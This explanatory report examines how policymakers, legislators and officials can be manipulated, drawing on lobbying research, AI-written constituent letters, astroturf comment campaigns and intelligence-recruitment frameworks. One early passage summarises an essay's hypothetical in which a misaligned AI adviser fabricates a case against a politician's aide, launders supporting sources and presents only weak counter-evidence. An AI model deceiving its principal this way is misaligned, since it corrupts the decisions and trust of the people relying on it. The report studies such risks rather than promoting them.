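# Targeted AI manipulation of policymakers, executives and other key decision-makers

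## What is targeted manipulation of decision-makers, and why might a few people matter more than millions?

Targeted manipulation of decision-makers is the attempt to change what a particular minister, judge, general or chief executive decides by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Courtiers and spies practised it long before computers. It has become a topic in AI policy because language models (AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, write and converse) can do much of the work of researching a person, writing to them in a convincing voice, imitating someone they trust, or advising them day to day. Most public discussion of AI and persuasion concerns voters. The EU's voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI covers both targets. Its definition of harmful manipulation, reproduced in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral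 Processes* (2025), includes the phrase "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, fair or unfair, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as a form of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or degrades the target's ability to reason. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. The study keeps coercion separate because it removes options by force, and nudging because it rearranges the options on offer.

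Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. A definition that suits official life has to cover both open pressure and hidden tricks, so it should include influence that works by deceiving someone, bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. One popular definition requires secrecy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leans that way when it describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most of us still call manipulative. A minister who takes forty calls in a weekend from the same ally knows they are being pressured and may still give in from exhaustion.

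Manipulation is hardest to identify when it consists of selecting what to present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both are true, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. Every briefing paper involves similar choices, since its author must leave things out and put some option first. Making those choices is not in itself manipulation. But an aide who puts an option first because the minister never reads past the first paragraph is manipulating the minister, or is close to it. An outsider who saw only the paper could not tell this aide from one who had no such motive.

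### Who the targets are and how influence reaches them

A decision-maker is a person whose choice binds many others, or an aide whose briefing largely settles that choice. The definition includes aides because a head of government may sign dozens of documents in a day after reading a one-page summary of each, and in most cases the person who wrote the summary effectively made the decision.

Influence can reach a decision-maker by four routes. One is an open message from outside, such as a letter, meeting, report or advertisement, whose origin is more or less visible. AI makes such messages easy to write, but it does not make anyone read them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests that the main bottleneck is probably getting exposure or engagement, and its participants were paid to engage with the AI system. Nobody can pay a finance minister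 to do the same, so the scarce resource is access, meaning the chance to put a case to a decision-maker or their senior staff.

An impostor gains access by posing as someone the target already trusts, sometimes with a deepfake, which is AI-generated audio, video or an image made to pass as a real person. A recruited or captured human adviser already has access. A recruited adviser knowingly works for someone else, while a captured adviser may be sincere but has slowly absorbed an outside interest's perspective.

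The remaining route is an AI adviser, a language model that a decision-maker or their staff consults for facts, options or recommendations. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes how this could go wrong with systems much more capable than people. In its scenario, a politician's AI has a good record, and the one time the politician overruled it, the state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI builds a false case that a longtime aide is disloyal. A think-tank report, a flood of constituents' emails and a remark from the chief of staff seem to confirm the story, but all three trace back in part to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest version of it.

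One commenter replied that technical advisers have always had slants, and that democracies have coped. The author answered that human advisers never stood between a leader and nearly everything the leader read. The disagreement seems to depend on whether leaders would still have independent sources. A slanted AI resembles a slanted economist if they do, but not if the same AI also summarises its critics for them. Both sides offer arguments without evidence, and the essay assumes the worst case about how hard it is to control the AI's aims.

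### The arithmetic of leverage

The case for worrying about the few rests on a short formula:

*effect of influence = change in the chance that a person decides differently × effect of that decision on the outcome*

Suppose an official will approve a measure with probability *p*. The measure takes effect with probability *a* if the official approves and *b* if not. The overall chance that it takes effect is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). Raising *p* by some amount therefore raises the overall chance by that amount times (*a* − *b*). The difference *a* − *b* is 1 when the official's choice settles the matter and 0 when it changes nothing.

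If eight members of a nine-member committee have split four to four, the ninth member's vote decides the outcome, so (*a* − *b*) is 1. Someone who raises that member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% might not leave the member feeling persuaded, but the chance of the committee voting yes also rises by 10 percentage points.

In an election with ten million voters, if 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, one side loses 100,000 votes and the other gains them, so the margin moves by 2 percentage points. That is enough for a candidate trailing 49.5% to 50.5% to win, but not for one trailing 45% to 55%.

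Campaigners do not know the margin beforehand, so it is fairer to compare the odds of changing the result. Suppose that polls show a dead heat and that the real margin scatters around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 2-point push then changes the winner about 16% of the time. If the polls put the candidate 10 points behind, the figure is about 3%. So in a dead heat the mass campaign is more likely to change the result than the nudge to the committee member. But the campaign has to get 100,000 people to switch their votes, while the nudge has to make one person lean a little further. Whether AI can shift even 1% of an electorate is also disputed. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks that AI persuasion is nowhere near skewing election results. Still, AI makes trying cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*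 (2026) found that AI beat both expert and lay persuaders, and noted that powerful actors could use it in place of the professionals they now employ.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set the UK's main interest rate, shows how one member's vote can change the outcome. In November 2025 it voted 5–4 to hold the rate at 4%, according to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025). Four of the five who voted to hold worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, the chair, Andrew Bailey, thought the risks were more balanced but saw "value in waiting for further evidence". By the next meeting, six weeks later, inflation had fallen from 3.8% to 3.2%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) records another 5–4 vote, this time to cut the rate to 3.75%, with Bailey the only member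 to change his vote.

Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated Bailey, who had explained in print what sort of evidence would persuade him and then received it. Still, anyone could learn from the published minutes which member was wavering and over what, and someone trying to sway the vote would need to know both. A single member's leverage also depends on how close the vote is. In November 2026 the same committee voted 8–1 to raise the rate back to 4% (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026), so changing one member's vote would not have changed the outcome.

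### Where the argument fails

The second factor of the formula is smaller when power is shared. The committee example assumed that the other eight members split four–four, but an outsider rarely knows that in advance. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, they split evenly only 27% of the time, and the same 10-point nudge changes the probability of the outcome by 2.7 points. If each has a 70% chance of voting yes, they split evenly about 14% of the time, and the nudge changes it by 1.4 points. Where several people must all consent, any one of them can block a measure but none can pass it alone, so manipulation is more likely to succeed at blocking a decision than at producing one.

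Staff reduce the first factor by filtering what reaches the leader. If one letter in twenty gets past the private office, a letter that would have moved its reader by 10 points moves the decision by half a point on average. Filtering protects the leader but exposes the people who do it, so the definition of a decision-maker should include aides. An AI system that sorts the correspondence is in the same position.

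Some decisions do not last. Someone who had tricked the Bank's committee into its December 2025 cut would have gained less than eleven months of a slightly lower rate. But the December minutes mention a high bar for policy reversals, because they can damage credibility. Other policies last much longer. *How long do policy changes matter?* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tracked more than 800 state policies that had gone to close referendums in the United States since 1900, and compared those that barely passed with those that barely failed. A century later, just under 80% of those that barely passed were in force, against just under 40% of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention after the vote and nobody reopens the question.

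These were votes by the public rather than decisions by a single official, but Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation. He found less persistence where there was room to bargain, as with taxes, because a defeated proposal often came back in a weaker form. If inattention keeps policies in place, obscure decisions deserve more concern than famous ones, because a small group has the power to make them and few people will review them later.

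Detection is a greater risk for manipulators when they target a powerful person than when they target voters. A minister who sees through a fabricated story can call the security service, warn colleagues and turn against the cause, whereas a voter who sees through one ignores it and other voters go on believing it. If an unnoticed approach raises the chance of a favourable decision by 10 percentage points and a detected one lowers it by 30, the attempt does the manipulator more harm than good once the chance of detection passes 25%. The risk grows when several people share power. A manipulator who must work on ten people, each with an independent 10% chance of noticing, faces a 65% chance that at least one will. Open persuasion largely avoids this risk because it involves little concealment.

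### When the public has to be moved

Persuading a leader who needs public consent is not enough to change policy. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this constraint mathematically and has nearly the opposite emphasis, on persuading the public. In the model, a ruling elite already knows which of two policies it wants, and nobody tries to change its mind. It can enact that policy only with the support of half the public. It can spend resources to gain more support, but each additional gain takes more resources than the last.

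In an illustrative example, using a form that Kunievsky also uses, the elite's preferred policy is worth 1 unit to it, and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². An elite with 35% support needs another 15 points to reach half. These cost 0.56 units, less than the policy is worth, so it goes ahead. With 25% support, it would need 25 points at a cost of 1.56 units, so it doesn't try. If AI cuts the cost to 4*x*², winning over half of a wholly hostile public costs 1 unit, the same as the policy is worth.

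The elite's preferred policy may also change from one period to the next. An evenly divided public then suits the elite, because a small push in either direction gives a majority. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or pulls it towards 50–50, and that it pulls faster as persuasion gets cheaper. When two opposed elites alternate in power, a divided public is just as easy for the rival to win over. The elite in office may therefore prefer to push support into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", so far from the middle that the rival will not pay to undo it. If shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*², the semi-lock begins at 70% support. If it costs 4*x*², the semi-lock requires unanimity. When Kunievsky solved the long-run contest numerically, low costs led both elites back to an even split.

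The model contains no data on real persuasion. Its majority rule suits a referendum or a contested tax, but it poorly fits an export licence, a merger ruling or an order to fire, because the public has no vote on these and often learns of them afterwards. Even where voters do decide, leaders may help to form their views. *Decision shapers*, a study of Swiss referendums, starts from the idea that voters find complex proposals hard to understand and may take cues from their representatives. Representatives' influence is hard to isolate, since constituencies tend to elect people who already agree with them.

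Kunievsky also assumes that changing the minds of a small group is much easier than changing a society's, and that the elite sees the true state of the world before it picks a policy. Real leaders, however, learn about the world from briefings. An outsider who could distort a briefing would redirect everything the leader then spent on persuading the public. Leaders therefore become more valuable targets as mass persuasion becomes cheaper for them.

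## How do lobbyists change legislators' decisions, and what does AI add?

Much of what goes into a leader's briefings comes from lobbyists, who are paid to put a client's case to officials. Political scientists have studied them since at least the 1960s, so lobbying offers some of the best evidence on how much an outsider can influence a decision-maker by ordinary methods. It also shows which of those methods depend on work that a language model can now do.

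### Three accounts of what lobbyists do

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) gives several reasons to doubt that lobbying is commonly a simple trade, in which an interest group gives money to a legislator's campaign and the legislator votes the group's way. Nobody can enforce the bargain if the legislator takes the money and votes the other way. The prices also look too low. The economist Thomas Stratmann analysed two American farm bills and found that farm groups won votes with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. A group buying votes should also spend its money on undecided legislators, whose votes might change the result, but groups give most to legislators who already agree with them and would probably have voted their way for nothing.

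Other theorists see lobbying as persuasion. A lobbyist often knows more than a legislator about how a policy would work, or how voters in the district feel about it, and can change the legislator's mind by sharing some of this knowledge. The legislator has to allow for the lobbyist's motive to distort it. This theory also predicts that lobbyists will focus mostly on undecided legislators, along with a few wavering allies whom the other side might win over. Hall and Deardorff report that in practice lobbyists concentrate on their allies, approach the undecided infrequently and avoid their opponents.

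One explanation is that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to change minds. They provide a legislative subsidy, which consists of information, drafting and labour. To influence policy, a legislator has to write amendments, count votes and persuade colleagues, and no office has enough time to do this for every cause its member supports. A lobbyist who specialises in one of those causes can do part of the work, so the legislator gets more done on it while acting entirely on their own convictions.

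The strongest allies make the best targets for lobbyists, as a small example shows. Suppose two legislators each have 100 hours of staff time a month. A committed ally devotes 60% of all the work available to pension reform, and a lukewarm one devotes 10%. A lobbyist gives each office pension research that would have taken ten hours to produce, so each now has 110 hours of work to divide. Work on pensions rises from 60 hours to 66 in the ally's office and from 10 to 11 in the other. Both gains are smaller than ten hours because the offices shift some of their own time to other causes. The lobbyist can do better by working alongside the staff, adding one hour for every hour they spend on pensions. If the offices keep to their original timetables, the ally's 60 hours become 120 and the lukewarm legislator's 10 become 20. Hall and Deardorff think matching is more realistic, since a legislator's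 staff usually have to work with a lobbyist to make use of the help.

The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will favour their strongest allies, especially those who chair committees or otherwise get more done per hour. It also explains why congressional offices welcome think tanks and consumer groups that have no campaign money to offer. But later research finds that groups lobby legislators who are undecided or nearly so, as well as their allies. Hall and Deardorff allow for some of this, and present their subsidy theory as a complement to the other two accounts.

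A subsidy can change what a legislature does without changing anyone's opinion, because it affects which causes get an office's attention. It also requires little deceit. Most groups' aims are public, and a lobbyist whom legislators catch lying can lose both the argument and their career. Hall and Miler (2021) extend the account to oversight, where lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge a government agency. Outsiders can then reach, through a legislator, regulators who would never speak to them directly.

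### Why the effects are hard to measure

Lobbyists choose their targets, so comparing the votes of lobbied and unlobbied legislators does not reliably show the effect of lobbying. Suppose lobbying has no effect. A group lobbies fifty legislators, 90% of whom would have voted its way anyway, and ignores fifty others, 10% of whom would have. A researcher would find an 80-point gap between the two sets and might credit it to the lobbying. Now suppose lobbying does work, and the group lobbies only doubters, raising their support from 30% to 50%, while firm supporters stay at 90%. The same comparison would make lobbying appear to reduce support by 40 points.

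Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, describe a further problem with studies of political donations. A legislator may help someone who has donated only to other politicians, in the hope of receiving a first donation. Comparing legislators who received a donor's money with those who didn't will then understate the money's effect. Kalla and Broockman also cite a survey of campaign finance research in which more than three-quarters of the studies were inconclusive or contradicted the rest.

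Existing policy is also hard to change, which makes its defenders look more skilful than they are. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the US federal government, and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. After four years, policy had not changed on roughly 60% of the issues. The better-funded side did not reliably win, partly because rich and poor groups often fought on the same side. Existing policy also already reflected the victories of whoever had been strong in the past, so money may have mattered earlier. The results suggest that an outsider who wants a new policy, however well equipped, will usually not get it within four years.

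### What the experiments found

Field experiments avoid the problem of chosen targets by assigning the treatment at random. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices described these members as donors, while the otherwise identical emails to the rest described them as constituents.

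| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices told that they would be meeting donors were about as likely as other offices to grant a meeting, but a member or chief of staff was much more likely to attend. This happened in 8 of the 64 offices that heard about donors and in 3 of the other 127. These numbers are small, but a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The experiment could not show whether access changed policy, because the bill never reached a vote and only nine more legislators cosponsored it during the study, the same share in each group.

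Clients also pay lobbyists for their personal connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed lower for a long time. The fall was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The lobbyists still had their knowledge of procedure and policy, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Revenue is only indirect evidence of influence, though, since clients may overestimate what a connection can get them.

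Information can change policymakers' minds. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after learning them. In one experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than municipalities whose mayors were not told.

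*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two American state legislatures. Three real lobbyists, including a citizen advocate and the president of a trade association, gave randomly chosen legislators policy expertise on existing bills. This had no detectable effect on whether the legislators cosponsored the bills or posted in support of them. The same kind of expertise did influence legislators' positions when a member of the legislature's own staff supplied it.

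The Brazilian advice was cheap to follow and few people opposed it, which may explain some of the contrast. But the comparison between lobbyist and staffer comes from the same research project, and it suggests that legislators give less weight to information from people with an interest in the outcome. The null result is hard to explain with persuasion theory, but it does little to weaken the subsidy account, because offering a random legislator facts about a finished bill is different from helping a chosen ally write one.

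Legislators do seem to respond to voters. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist, tested this in New Hampshire with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Its supporters emailed some legislators, chosen at random, and did not email others. Bergan told MSUToday (2023) that the emails increased support on critical votes, and the published estimate of the increase is about 20 percentage points. In a later experiment in Michigan that used telephone calls, Bergan (2015) found that legislators who received at least one call were 11–12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how safe their seat was. These effects are large for so little effort, but both experiments took place in state legislatures, where a few messages from voters may be unusual. A member of Congress who gets thousands a week might barely notice them.

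Voters' messages may work because officials know little about what voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked roughly 100 senior congressional aides to estimate their constituents' support for various policies, then compared the estimates with survey data (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2019). The aides were often badly wrong and tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had less accurate impressions. The groups may have misled them, or aides who already had inaccurate impressions may have sought out those groups. Either way, aides who don't know what their constituents think are good targets for anyone who claims to know.

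### What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

Much of a legislative subsidy is office work that language models do well. A lobbyist can now spend an afternoon turning one policy paper into 435 briefings, one for each US House district. But legislators' staff have the same tools, and a legislator whose office can produce a decent speech in ten minutes has less need for a lobbyist to write it.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional staff are using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and have swamped the House lawyers who put members' ideas into proper legal form. The lawyers say that fixing such a bill takes longer than drafting one. The scarce skill is now knowing whether a clause does what its author intends, which a lobbyist with twenty years' experience in pension law can still offer. An allied legislator's overworked staff may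 accept the lobbyist's corrections without checking them, which gives the lobbyist more room to add something unnoticed.

AI has also made it easier to monitor legislators. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, describes a program that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, built largely with Claude. In about six weeks it processed 114,647 social media posts, about 2,700 a day, mostly from House members and journalists. It tracked the party's factions, logged who defended Jeffries against attacks, and drafted lines for him to use. Jeffries' office said that he had not known about the program and had never used its material. An outside group could build a similar program, because anyone could buy the posts from X. It would help a lobbyist work out which members were firm allies and which were wavering, but only from their public statements, whereas head counts before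 a close vote depend on what members say in private.

There is less evidence about how lobbying firms use AI. Campaigns & Elections' *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (2026) promotes software for writing the weekly reports that firms send to clients. The article is sponsored, so it shows what a vendor expects firms to buy but gives little evidence of how firms influence anyone. Still, writing these reports takes hours that a lobbyist could spend with legislators.

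If every group can produce good briefings, officials will receive more than they can read and will have to choose on some other basis. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, finds that members of Congress favour visitors who bring either electoral support or useful information. If AI makes information plentiful, electoral support may count for more. Trust should also matter more, because a well-written analysis from a stranger no longer shows that somebody put in the work. Legislators can still rely on a lobbyist they have known for years, who has a reputation to lose.

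In *Limits of Lobbying*, legislators discounted expertise from lobbyists but accepted it from staff. An AI model that staff use every day may come to seem more like a colleague than a lobbyist, regardless of who shaped its answers, so legislators might accept its expertise too. Nobody has tested this on legislators.

### Machine-written constituents

Lobbyists can also influence officials indirectly, by getting voters to write to them. Bergan's experiments suggest that these messages influence legislators' decisions, and AI can now produce them without any voters taking part. This is manipulation, because officials think they are hearing from the public when they are not.

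In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether legislators would notice that AI had written a letter to them. Student volunteers wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers gave GPT-3, an early language model much weaker than today's, a sample letter for each side of each issue and had it write others. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they then sent about 32,000 emails to state legislators across the United States, half written by students and half by GPT-3. They measured whether legislators replied. In their own account for Brookings, Kreps and Kriner reason that a busy legislator would not reply to a message that was clearly robotic.

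Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reported that the more than 7,100 legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. With about 16,000 letters of each kind, the gap is small but unlikely to be chance, so some recipients probably sensed that something was off. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, and GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though not by a statistically significant margin. A reply is weak evidence of influence, since an aide may send the same polite paragraph to everyone. The experiment shows that machine-written letters could pass as constituents' mail six years ago, but it did not measure whether they changed a vote.

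The damage depends on how quickly officials adjust. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the district feels strongly about a bill. A flood of letters arrives 80% of the time when the district feels strongly and 10% of the time when it doesn't. When a flood arrives, the legislator should raise the estimate to 77%. Now suppose cheap software makes floods arrive 60% of the time even when the district doesn't feel strongly. The same flood then justifies an estimate of only 36%. A legislator who hasn't noticed the change will still believe 77% and give way to a public that may not care. One who has noticed will mostly ignore the mail, including letters that real people wrote.

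In the best-documented recent case, the board of Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules to shift households from gas heaters to electric ones. Items on its agenda usually draw no more than a handful of comments. The board, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, rejected the rules 7–5 in June 2025, although its staff had estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a firm that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

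That headline goes beyond what anyone has established. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the firm offers it to clients. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about them. The three denials show that some messages went out in people's names without their knowledge, but five replies are too few to estimate how many.

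It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly had an influence, and Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting his own campaign in a sponsored article. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides. With a margin that narrow, the emails or any of the other pressures may have been enough to defeat them.

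Officials elsewhere have had similar experiences. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, but the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign as well. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group used a rival platform, Speak4, to email air regulators. At least ten messages were sent without the named sender's consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club isn't neutral, since it supported the California rules, but the count comes from the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

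People were faking public support before language models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, received 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules. Investigators later found that about 18 million were fake, and that a single college student had submitted millions of them. Until September 2026, a single submission could add up to 999,999 to the comment count on regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments, because the form asked how many people the submission represented and added whatever number the sender typed. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried this on one proposal, and its displayed total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when the true figure was about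 164,000.

AI adds the ability to word each letter in a mass campaign differently. Staff can spot 20,000 copies of a form letter and count them as one campaign, but if the wording varies, the letters seem to come from 20,000 people acting separately. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI detector classed 131 of 144 comments from recent FCC proceedings as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The commenters were mainly companies and trade groups, whose lawyers have little reason to fake mass support. Another detector flagged about 30% of several hundred comments to the Department of Education on changes to student aid, though its maker sells the product and such tools can both miss AI text and flag human writing. A flagged comment may also come from a real person who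 wanted help with the wording.

The effect of large numbers of fake comments depends on who reads them. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies have to address the substance of distinct arguments, so the ten-thousandth letter making the same point should add nothing. Elected board members have no such rule to follow and have good reason to care about numbers. Sending many fake comments is therefore likely to work best on politicians and on boards like the one in California, while AI that invents plausible new arguments would cause more trouble for a federal agency.

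Some agencies have begun to use AI to read the comments too. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses them with a generative AI tool, and quotes former officials who warn that courts may overturn rules made this way. A more basic problem, according to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is that the law treats written comments and replies as signs that people have thought about each other's arguments, and they are poor signs when drafting and summarising take little effort. The essay also discusses the objection that officials were often too attached to their proposals to listen anyway, but describes the evidence for this as unclear.

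### Does cheap lobbying help small groups or rich ones?

The hopeful view is that AI will let groups such as tenants' associations do research they could never afford before. In the subsidy account, groups without money gain access by providing useful work, so making that work cheaper should give more of them access. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) provides some experimental support. Participants wrote mock comments on a proposed policy, some with a language model's help and some without. Those who had help found the task easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher at every level of education. The help did not improve participants' understanding of the policy, so officials may receive better-worded comments from people who could not answer a question about them.

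AI might also help officials notice good arguments from unknown people. *AI Could Shore Up Democracy*, an essay on Schneier on Security, proposes using language models to pick out comments that don't fit the common patterns. It argues that without such help, officials tend to fall back on asking who donated the most or who employs their former staff.

Sceptics reply that rich groups can buy the same tools and have more to combine them with. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research that found a huge gap between individuals' comments on federal rules, which tend to be general, and the submissions of well-resourced groups. AI can narrow the gap in the writing, but a company also has private data, lawyers who know which argument a court would take seriously, and former officials who can get a meeting. The donor experiment and the revenue figures for lobbyists who had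 worked for senators suggest that such connections, which a language model does not supply, are worth a lot.

Who gains from AI probably depends on how officials choose what to read and whom to meet. In the Arsenault and Kreps experiment, AI raised quality by similar amounts for everyone. If an official reads every comment that meets some standard, such a rise brings weak comments up to the standard and does little for those already above it, so small groups benefit. If the official has time for only the ten best, the ranking stays much the same, and near-ties go to people the official already knows. Federal agencies are closer to the first case because they must address each substantive point. Legislators are closer to the second because they have time to meet only some of the people who ask. A small group with a good language model should therefore expect more from writing to a regulator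 than from asking a senator for a meeting.

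## How do intelligence services recruit and steer officials, and which steps can AI take over?

Intelligence services, like lobbyists, have trouble getting access to a few busy people, but they can secretly recruit someone who already works near the decision. Retired officers have described in print how they do this, as have prosecutors in court. We can use their accounts to ask which parts of the work a language model could do, and whether recruiting an insider changes what governments decide.

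### The recruitment cycle

A case officer works for the intelligence service, and an agent is someone the officer recruits. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Burkett in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a cycle of six steps. The officer first spots people who could supply what the service needs, then assesses whether a candidate really has access to it and what might motivate them. During development, the officer builds a relationship and sees how the candidate responds to small requests. The officer then recruits the candidate by asking for a secret commitment. Handling covers the years of meetings, training and tasks that follow. Finally, the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the relationship. A CIA job advert still lists the first five steps as a case officer's duties.

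Early work in the recruitment cycle is mostly research and conversation, and to the target it can look like ordinary professional networking. A trade official who accepts a paid consultation with a foreign firm may not learn for months, if ever, who the client is.

### Why people agree

Case officers traditionally use the mnemonic MICE to explain why people spy: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. Of those active in the first 32 years of that period, 47% said they did it for money, and the share rose to 74% among those exposed in the 1980s. These figures rely on the explanations of spies who were caught, so they may not describe spies in general.

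Burkett thinks MICE leads officers to look for weaknesses and then misjudge the people they recruit. Coerced agents tend to be resentful and do as little as they can. An agent who believes in the cause can go from committed partner to hired help if officers pay him and cut off the money as a punishment. The CIA's wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, told trainees in capital letters not to try to buy people.

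His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, intending to sell information just once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB cared only about his safety, and asked how it could protect him if it didn't know who might inform on him. Ames then wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union. The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had every reason to flatter himself, but money alone does not explain why Ames gave away far more than he had planned to sell.

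Burkett proposes replacing MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, under the mnemonic RASCLS.

| Principle | The tendency behind it | How it appears in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel obliged to return favours | The officer helps with a visa or some minor problem |
| Authority | People defer to rank and expertise | The officer hints at a powerful organisation behind the offer |
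| Scarcity | People value what may soon be gone | The officer presents the offer as a passing chance |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | A harmless document comes before a secret one |
| Liking | People go along with those who resemble or praise them | The officer finds shared interests and family circumstances |
| Social proof | People copy others when they are unsure | The officer mentions others who made the same choice |

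Burkett calls this framework more effective than the old one and cites decades of experiments in support. But the experiments he describes mostly involve small requests, while an agent may be risking execution. In an anecdote he borrows from Cialdini, the request is for a few dollars: a Boy Scout offers a man a five-dollar circus ticket, then sells him two one-dollar chocolate bars instead, even though the man doesn't like chocolate. Burkett also doesn't compare officers trained on one list with officers trained on the other, and the old cases he rereads often fit both lists. For example, Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s to support a wife and a mistress, but he also had a case officer who reminded him of his older brother.

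The two lists can both be useful because they cover different stages of recruitment. MICE describes what might make a person open to an approach. Some of that leaves a trace in debts, missed promotions or political posts, which software that reads records could help find. RASCLS describes how a relationship develops once it has begun, and software that converses could help with that.

### Spies and agents of influence

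Unlike a spy, who takes secrets, an agent of influence steers decisions for a foreign state while seeming to act independently. One person can do both, but the two activities leave different evidence. Spies have to copy or memorise information and pass it on, which gives investigators something to look for. An agent of influence may do nothing beyond normal duties such as giving advice, arranging meetings and editing drafts, so any crime would lie in the hidden relationship with the foreign state.

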